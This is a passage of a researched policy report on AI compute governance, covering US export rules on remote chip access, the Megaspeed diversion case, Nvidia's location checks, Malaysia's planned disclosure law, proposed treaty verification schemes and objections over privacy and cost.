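This is probably the strongest part of the rule. FinCEN can only penalise a bank for weak checks after it finds them, whereas a data centre that refuses to describe its checks may lose its supply of chips immediately. But the person asking the questions works for a company that wants to make the sale. A false but plausible answer could get past a salesperson, or even a conscientious compliance officer who can't see the centre's billing records.

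#### Exceptions, monthly reports and deadlines

An exception covers computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exception excludes systems that generate new content, but the same chips can run both kinds of system, so someone has to be able to tell which kind a customer is running. The law firms' accounts include no technical method for doing this.

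A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US thinks the risk of diversion is higher there. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the five countries, recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US need no licence as long as BIS receives monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report names the companies in the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Law firms disagree about who must file, with WilmerHale saying it is the supplier and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) putting the duty on the American recipient.

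Data centres already serving restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and a pending application isn't enough. This deadline applies to centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing. The rule doesn't define that phrase, but BIS seems to have the 12 million TPP limit in mind.

It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. The bureau previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let it control remote access to chips, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A data centre or cloud company that lost business because of the new rule could cite this history in court to challenge it.

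#### What the rule does not require

The rule does not require anyone to keep a continuous log of what each chip computes, or to send telemetry to the government. A data centre does not even have to send BIS a regular list of its customers. The table shows where each kind of information goes.

| Information | Who has to obtain or supply it | When BIS gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns or controls a data centre's customers | The data centre checks; the supplier asks about the checks and keeps records | If it investigates or someone applies for a licence |
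| Chips sent to American-owned recipients in the five countries | The supplier or the recipient | Every month |
| Capacity available to restricted companies | The data centre, with the supplier asking about it | If it investigates or someone applies for a licence |
| Use only for a recommender system | The exporter | When the exporter claims the exception |
| Hours used, load on the chips, type of job | Nobody | Not as a matter of course |

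The limit applies to access to chips, not how much they are used. As the law firms describe it, the length of access doesn't matter. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay under the limit, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week, even though that is far less computing. The limit is easy to apply because an operator can count chips from its ordinary billing records without reading any data on the chips. But compliance reveals little about the size of the models anyone trained.

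The rule may still lead to better records. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. An operator that has to defend its count to BIS would be wise to keep time-stamped records of who had access to which machines.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-documented test of the checks that existed before this rule. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed por el presunto desvío* (2026) calls it Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

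Press reports allege that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China, which would be smuggling. They separately allege that it kept chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented them to Chinese companies, which could be legal before November 2026. BIS now maintains that exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company was the real buyer or used more than half of a data centre's computing, but that requirement did not cover smaller rentals. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

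The US government has confirmed only the outline of its investigation into Megaspeed. In a joint statement in mid-November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce had opened the case in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

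Other details come from news reports and unnamed officials. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of *New York Times* reporting, describes an earlier visit, in September 2024, when a BIS official found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia. US officials worried that someone might ship it elsewhere after the inspection, and suspected that other chips had already gone to China, but they had no firm proof. More recently, Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, in a Shanghai data centre with reported links to Alice Huang. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

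As the boxes show, an inspector who visits once can count the machines in a building that day, but can't tell where they will be next month or who will use them. Repeated inventories would have helped track the machines, and customer records would have helped identify their users.

A company's own sales ban has weaknesses too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia banned it, and has asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, such as Speedmatrix in Malaysia. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from a conservative site critical of the Commerce Department, reports both points and says that the department has answered neither. Speedmatrix rented data-centre space for its own servers, according to Malaysia's trade ministry, so the building's owner may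 not have known who used the chips.

Missing records were only part of the problem. By the summer of 2025 the government had asked for Nvidia's sales records, inspected Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive. It could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts every supplier's exports to the companies on it, but had not done so by mid-November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the company listed for months and that the decision was up to the Commerce Department. BIS has since blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

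Governments also cooperated poorly. RedState cites two people familiar with the case who say Singapore asked for American help in tracing servers and received little. Better usage logs might have shown whether Chinese companies were renting Megaspeed's chips, but they would not have made an agency act on a suspicion it already had.

### Nvidia's customer and location checks

The case became a political scandal in November 2026 because of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Some US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and investigators have not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. The company announced stricter checks on its customers a week later, the day before he answered questions in Congress.

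Nvidia will require companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery and apply the new remote-access rule worldwide. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* lists these measures and several new compliance posts, including a chief compliance officer who reports to both Huang and the board.

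The technology is about a year old. XTB's *A New Era for Nvidia's Chips* (December 2025) described it as an optional update that used a chip's telemetry and confidential computing to establish which country the chip was in. Nvidia says the software now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a very small share of the millions in operation.

Compulsory reporting should help against smuggling. Someone who moved chips from Malaysia to Shanghai would have to fake their reports or explain why the chips had stopped reporting from Malaysia. But a chip in a box sends no reports, so an auditor would need Nvidia's sales records to notice that it was missing. Nvidia's announced requirement also excludes American companies, and the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

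Location software does not identify who is renting a chip, so Nvidia still depends on its customers' own checks for that. Nvidia reportedly told cloud partners earlier to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That is just under the 50% at which BIS says an exporter already needed a licence, although BIS's test measures a single restricted company's share of a data centre's computing. Such a cap would keep suppliers below the old threshold while leaving a great deal of computing for Chinese customers. A few per cent of a large data centre's capacity could easily exceed the new limit of about 750 H100s.

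Nvidia also has a commercial interest in how strict the controls are. Jensen Huang spent years arguing that the controls would let rivals such as Huawei take over the Chinese market. The company now says it trusts Congress and the administration to set limits, and it supports legislation to give the remote-access rule a clear legal basis.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

US rules work better if the countries that host the data centres also collect their own information. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which at least 55 are operating. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has acknowledged that some companies rented space in the country's data centres, imported GPUs and then sent the chips abroad. On 12 November 2026 he announced that a new law would make data centres disclose their location, operators, large cloud customers, electricity use and the number of GPUs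 they import.

The plan has since narrowed. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers and is still asking Washington to clarify the November rule. The Digital Ministry is drafting the data-centre bill and expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027, so the February deadline for US licences could pass before Malaysia has any disclosure law. For now, Malaysia relies on its Strategic Trade Act 2010 and on requirements from July 2025 for exporting and moving American AI chips.

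Those laws deal with where chips go. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari, asked on 12 November about investigating Speedmatrix, said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought its GPUs to use in its own data centres. By late November his ministry and other agencies were checking the company, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. A Malaysian disclosure rule would at least create a local record that investigators could compare with a seller's.

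Electricity figures are a weak way to count chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives several reasons. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000 watts, but either may draw less in use. GPUs drawing 10 megawatts in total could be about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s at full power, or about 16,400 H100s at the 610 watts in Larkmoor's sample entry. The real uncertainty is larger, because the electricity meter's reading also includes power for processors, memory, network equipment and cooling, which varies by site. A few thousand GPUs could easily be missing without the electricity figures showing it.

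Power data can still expose a crude fraud. If a company imported 10,000 GPUs for a site that drew almost no electricity for months, the chips would have to be in storage, broken or somewhere else. Comparing imports with power use might have raised questions about the boxes in Megaspeed's data centre. But new equipment often sits uninstalled for some time, so an official would have to visit the site to check. Johari has offered to confirm for US authorities which facilities hold particular GPUs. He hasn't said whether operators must disclose models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. Without those measures, Malaysia would find it hard to confirm much.

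### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Congress is close to making some of these checks law. Lawmakers have attached three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose agreement they needed. Negotiators were about to release the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it.

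The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would also make manufacturers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The chip industry opposed the bill. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, called the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and argued that a mandate could undermine trust in American chips. The feasibility objection is weaker now that Nvidia is requiring some customers to use its location software, although having software on 100,000 GPUs is little evidence of how well it would resist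 a determined smuggler.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Depending on their final wording, these provisions could settle some doubts about BIS's authority for the November rule. The third bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

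Supporters of export controls want both the location checks and the remote-access provisions because each deals with a different part of the Megaspeed allegations. Location checks could reveal that a chip had gone from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not that a chip still in Malaysia had been used to train a model for a customer in Shanghai.

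## The case for checks that do not rely on the data centre's own word

A cloud company's records are good evidence against a dishonest customer because the company usually has little reason to lie for that customer. Rival states can't rely on each other's companies in this way. If the US and China agreed to limit the models they train, either government could order its developers, cloud companies and chip designers to give the same false account. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for this situation in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe a Prover, which may be an entire state, that tries to show it has kept a rule, and a Verifier that checks.

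Their scheme still begins with the operators' own records. Companies would declare which large clusters they have and what each one has been doing. The Verifier would then try to establish whether these declarations are true and complete. Existing rules mostly require only the declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check the computing figures that developers report.

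Arms control offers a precedent for sharing logs between rivals. Under the START I treaty, which took effect in 1994, the US and Russia gave each other almost all the telemetry from their missile tests, along with the equipment to play it back. Inspectors also made hundreds of site visits in the treaty's first few years, so neither country depended on the telemetry alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both practices as models for AI.

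### Snapshots, training records and inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 large language model, sets out an early and detailed scheme for checking how AI chips are used. The scheme relies on the fact that a model's weights partway through training are the product of everything that has happened in the run so far. If inspectors can obtain some of those weights, the developer has to account for how they were produced.

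1. **The chip takes a snapshot.** Each chip in a large run holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, pauses it briefly and copies the slice to the owner's storage. It also calculates a hash, a short code that in practice no other file would produce, and keeps it where the owner can't alter it. The moments have to be random, or the owner could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.
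2. **The developer keeps a training record.** This contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals.
3. **Inspectors pick chips at random** from a register of everything the company owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. **The developer explains each hash.** It has to produce the matching slice of weights and a training record that leads to it.
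5. **The two sides test the record.** They repeat a few short stretches of the training, starting from one saved copy of the model, and see whether the result comes close to the next saved copy. An exact match is unlikely because of small variations in the hardware. They run the test on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so the inspectors learn whether the record passes without seeing the model or the data.
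6. **Inspectors compare the record with the rule,** for example a limit on total FLOP or a ban on certain training data.

As in a financial audit, a company that refuses to cooperate gives the inspectors a reason to suspect it.

### Why a small sample can catch a long run

Inspectors can expose an illegal training run by finding just one of the chips used in it. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,000 of them, or 4%, to train a model for another year after it has reached a treaty's limit. A chip picked at random has a 96% chance of not being one of the 4,000. The chance that two picks both miss is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, and the chance that 57 picks all miss is 0.96^57, or just under 10%. Inspecting 57 of the 100,000 chips would therefore give inspectors about a 90% chance of catching the company.

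A few of the guilty chips might not hold a snapshot. In Shavit's example, each chip takes one every ten days on average, at random, which gives it a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. The chance that a single pick finds evidence is then 3.8% instead of 4%, and the inspectors need 60 picks, or five a month. In general, the number of inspections needed is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − qs)

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the owner's chips that took part, and s is the chance that such a chip holds an incriminating snapshot.

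If the company used fewer chips for longer, inspectors, who return every month, would have more chances to catch it. Shavit calculates that this tactic raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Snapshots from before the model reached the limit are not evidence of a breach, because the developer could have stopped training there. The guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, and an inspectorate that wanted to catch smaller breaches would have to set its own threshold lower.

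Smaller runs and larger stocks of chips both require more inspections. The invented company's extra year of training is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP by the same owner would take about 770 inspections a year. To catch a run of that size anywhere in the world, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was already more than half of what Shavit assumed, so that many inspectors might not be enough for long.

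The arithmetic is sound, but some of the steps it depends on don't work yet, and the fifth is the least certain. Its methods come from research on proving who owns a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. A state might also be willing to spend more on forging a record than the training cost. Shavit leaves a provably secure test as an open problem and suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret in the meantime, as the IAEA does.

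The firmware also cannot easily tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only those that the owner allows inspectors to monitor, which leaves a large gap if the owner is a hostile government.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, looked for ways to avoid relying on any single method. They reviewed existing proposals and interviewed 18 experts. They consider only work that takes thousands of AI chips several months, and break the Verifier's task into four questions:

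- Do the declarations describe the work accurately?
- Does the declared work follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres do anything else?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

A "layer" is a group of similar checks that, if fully developed, could answer all four questions without the other layers. The paper identifies six layers.

| Layer | What it adds | How ready it is | What it needs from the operator |
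|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips sign certificates showing which code and data produced a result | Versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them | Declared code, models and data to compare with the certificates |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and look for anything that doesn't fit the declared job | Needs development; the strongest versions require redesigned hardware next to the chips | Declared jobs, and traffic the Verifier can decrypt |
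| Sensors and repeat runs | Trusted computers repeat parts of declared jobs, while sensors such as power meters show whether those jobs account for all the work done | Unsolved technical problems; needs new sensors and secure computers | Declared jobs, with saved results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear | Access for staff to some of their employer's declarations |
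| Interviews | Staff give away violations through inconsistent answers | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted messages reveal violations | In use for other treaties, but effectiveness is unclear | Nothing |

All three technical layers treat the operator's records as claims to test, whereas Heim and colleagues would use a cloud company's records as evidence about its customer. Heim and colleagues' scheme centres on inferring from power and traffic whether a job is training or inference. Baker and colleagues would use this kind of check only as a supplement, because they consider it too coarse to answer any of the four questions fully. It also assumes that the readings have not been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that when the suspect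 runs the hardware, the chips themselves would have to prevent tampering with the telemetry.

The technical layers could eventually provide the most precise checks, but they are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering inside chips, and a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Replacing existing chips sooner would be expensive, and Baker and colleagues put the cost at $120 billion for 4 million H100s. The new chips might not be secure, since researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security features of Intel and AMD processors in 2024 alone. Ansari argues that a treaty only needs chips that show when somebody has tampered with them, not tamper-proof ones. The IAEA works to this standard, and it seems more achievable.

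The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. Many people work on a large model, and any of them might reveal a secret project. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could give such a project to a small, carefully vetted team, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed.

Six layers also give only limited assurance, because a cheat will exploit whatever the Verifier is worst at checking, which is probably whether hidden data centres exist. Sensors and network taps are no use in a building that nobody knows about. The technical solutions are to track every chip from the factory onwards or to make chips that cannot run without permission, but neither helps much with the millions of chips already sold.

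*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable method for detecting in advance that an AI system will do harm. This is a serious problem for any treaty about how models behave, but less so for one about how much computing goes into training, because chips, electricity and hours are physical quantities.

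### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their stated aim is to prevent anyone from creating it until that can be done safely, which they think could take decades. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computing instead.

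The US and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could put more than 10^23 FLOP into training them further. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computing in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

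Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to fit the other limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Larkmoor's 4,096 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three days. The November 2026 export rule applies only above about 750 H100s.

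#### Registering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and give an international body a register listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and ask permission before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

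Shavit's scheme needs a similar register, since inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know exists. For new chips, the register could start at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Each company that handled a chip would be responsible for it until it reached its owner, so inspectors would know whom to ask if chips went missing. Someone would also have to decide which chips to include. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer GPUs could also be used to break an agreement.

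Chips already in use are harder to register. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find, which includes clusters at their own limit of 16. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so setting the ban low leaves some time to find it.

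Inside the declared buildings, the operator's account of its jobs would be one of six suggested kinds of evidence, along with inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, controls in the chips, and repeat runs of declared jobs. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

#### How far the treaty reaches

The main objection is that the treaty would restrict far more than the most advanced AI. Its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, which would affect many people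 who never use a large cluster.

They reply that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that better methods get more out of the same computing power every year. They also point out that countries have accepted limits below what they already had, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the US and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They acknowledge that their plan would give up some benefits of AI and the US lead in the field, and that governments could misuse the monitoring.

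Whether the limits are excessive depends on the aim. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is needlessly low if the aim is to monitor the leading developers. It is easier to defend as a way to stop progress towards superintelligence, but only someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger is likely to think the sacrifice worthwhile. One technical assumption also looks dated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have become much more capable since then. Scher and colleagues also warn that inference is harder to monitor than training, and that delay would make the task harder still.

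Delay could also undermine an agreement after it has begun. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that it can hold only while the necessary monitoring costs neither country more than that country gains from cooperating. As each side adds chips during the pause, a secret project could catch up with the most advanced models sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. The MIRI draft would allow limits on annual chip production to prevent this.

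### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The US and China have not announced anything close to such an agreement. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The published terms did not include inspections, a chip register or a limit on training.

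The details of the channel are also thin. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify which incidents would count, what information each side would share or when the channel would open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. Even with these details settled, the channel would depend on each government to report its own problems.

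Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. GPU records would be little help in checking compliance, since they can show that a chip was running but not whether an officer approved a strike.

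Trump has also shown little interest in the kind of access inspectors would need. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up its technology to a country it was leading. Scher and colleagues expected such reluctance and suggest starting with small steps to build trust and transparency. The incident channel could be one of those steps, although the announcements don't commit either government to another.

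## The case against: privacy, commercial secrecy, cost and state reach

In early 2024, the US Commerce Department asked for comments on its plan to make cloud companies verify foreign customers and report some AI training. Trade associations, think tanks, a human-rights coalition and Microsoft replied. Most accepted the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but objected to the method. A few other critics reject the aim too, because they don't think governments should supervise computing on this scale.

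### Mueller's objection to governing AI separately

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has worked on communications policy since the 1980s. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "'AI governance' is just digital governance." In his view, "AI" is a loose label for the latest uses of an existing system of chips, networks, data and software. He argues that these uses are so varied, and so hard to tell apart from other computing, that a government can't regulate them separately. It would have to control chips, cloud companies, data and software in general, which would harm free expression, competition and experiment.

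The Internet Governance Project, which Mueller runs, applies this argument to a global halt in AI development. Its *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replies to Anthropic's call in June 2026 for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The group argues that the US, China and other powers wouldn't trust each other enough to stop, and that nobody could force a large state to comply even after catching it cheating. It says that a pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

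A rule that counts chips avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to define AI. With a high threshold, it would also exempt nearly all computing. It would still cover some companies that use large clusters for other work, such as ranking advertisements, but filing a report would be a small burden for them. Mueller's warning applies much more to the MIRI draft treaty, because monitoring every cluster bigger than 16 H100s comes close to supervising computing in general.

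Mueller also doubts that national controls can contain AI at all. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, he gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models spread even to countries that don't want them because anybody can copy them. Usage records can't stop models from spreading this way, and at most could help an investigator find out who trained a model and where.

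### What a log gives away

Usage logs would be useful to a competitor even though, as supporters of record keeping stress, they contain no code or training data. Anyone who saw the sample entry for Larkmoor Systems would learn that the company had kept 3,584 H100s on a single job since 21 February. Four weeks of similar entries would add up to about 2.4 million chip-hours, and multiplying that by the usual rental price would give a fair idea of the budget. If the job then ended and the same machines began exchanging steady traffic with the internet, a rival could guess that Larkmoor had finished training a model and launched it. An order for 40,000 more chips would reveal the scale of its next project.

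Cloud companies already keep such facts confidential, so a regulator with the real figures would hold information that investors and rivals can't get now.

Customer names are valuable too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies, told the Commerce Department that resellers guard their customer lists closely. A reseller rents machines from a bigger cloud company and rents them out again. If the bigger company had to verify the final customers, the reseller would have to give its list to a supplier that might want those customers for itself. Letting resellers do the checks and report directly to the authority would avoid this.

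Malaysia faces the same issue as it plans to make data centres disclose their large customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said in comments carried by The Straits Times that most operators there have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients and have never had to disclose this information. He added that colocation firms may know little about who ultimately uses the computing in their buildings. A new law can override confidentiality agreements, but colocation firms still can't report what they don't know. The law would have to put the duty on their tenants, or the firms would need new contracts that oblige tenants to name their customers.

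Tan wants a secure and confidential channel for officials to identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information. Other remedies reduce what the government receives. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the cloud company keeps a running total of chip-hours, which Ansari notes it can do without access to the customer's data or code. The company could then tell the government only that a named customer had passed the threshold, perhaps some months later. A thief would learn much less about a launch date from that report than from a daily log.

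Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, favour regulating AI through chips but concede that privacy and trade secrets are serious obstacles. They suggest that software on the chip should collect only a few critical pieces of information, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, or snapshots of the model's weights, and never the training data. The snapshots are far more sensitive than a yes-or-no report about a threshold, because the weights are the product itself. Shavit's inspection scheme protects them better by leaving the snapshots in the owner's storage and giving inspectors only the hashes.

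Every such limit also makes checking harder. An official who receives one total a year can't tell whether the provider made it up. Someone has to keep the detailed log in case of an audit, and the provider's own system, where the log already exists, is probably the least risky place for it.

### Personal data and leaks

Much of the criticism in 2024 was about ordinary people's privacy. CCIA (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include major cloud companies, pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, Americans included. It expected conflicts with the privacy laws of sixteen US states and with the EU's data protection law, which tells companies to collect no more personal data than they need. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank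 that agreed with the government's goal, also warned of new privacy risks. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means rented servers and storage.)

The Global Network Initiative, a human-rights coalition, predicted in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that "troves of customer data" would attract both hackers and government demands. It also noted that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars certain providers from giving customer information to the government without legal process, and that the Commerce Department hadn't explained how compulsory reports on foreign customers' training runs would comply with it. A department can't set aside an act of Congress by regulation, so a reporting duty of this kind may need a new law.

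Reports filed with governments can leak. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and other outlets published investigations based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious-activity reports that banks had filed with FinCEN. A collection of AI reports would contain far fewer names but might interest a foreign intelligence service more, as Sastry and colleagues feared. Even if the reports contained no code, a list of the largest training runs and their locations could help spies decide which data centre to break into.

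A high threshold avoids most of the personal privacy problem. The 2024 proposal defined cloud services so broadly that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought it might cover blog hosting, and the proposal's commentary named "proxy services", which people use to hide their location. A rule that applied only to customers with thousands of AI chips would collect personal details about few people other than those companies' directors and main owners. But a high threshold doesn't protect commercial secrets, because the rule would still cover the companies with the most valuable ones.

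Limiting how long providers store records would slightly reduce the risks to privacy and commercial secrecy. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep, for two years, a description of how they verified each customer. A shorter period would leave less for a hacker to steal, but an investigator might want the records to trace a harmful model long after its training ended.

### What compliance would cost

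The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the 2024 proposal would cost a total of between $270,672 and about $171 million a year. The highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest, probably largely because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the low estimate assumed 25 providers, while the census category that best fits the definition contains over 17,000 companies.

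The department expected companies to spend 245,229 hours learning the rule and setting up their identity checks, and 84,494 hours a year after that on updates and certificates. It allowed 20 minutes to verify a customer and another 20 to report a training run. The coalition called this wildly optimistic and cited a 2022 survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days and spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison with banks is reasonable for a company renting thousands of GPUs through several subsidiaries, though unfair for somebody renting a small web server. For such a company, even a $4,500 review would cost less than 0.05% of a $10 million contract.

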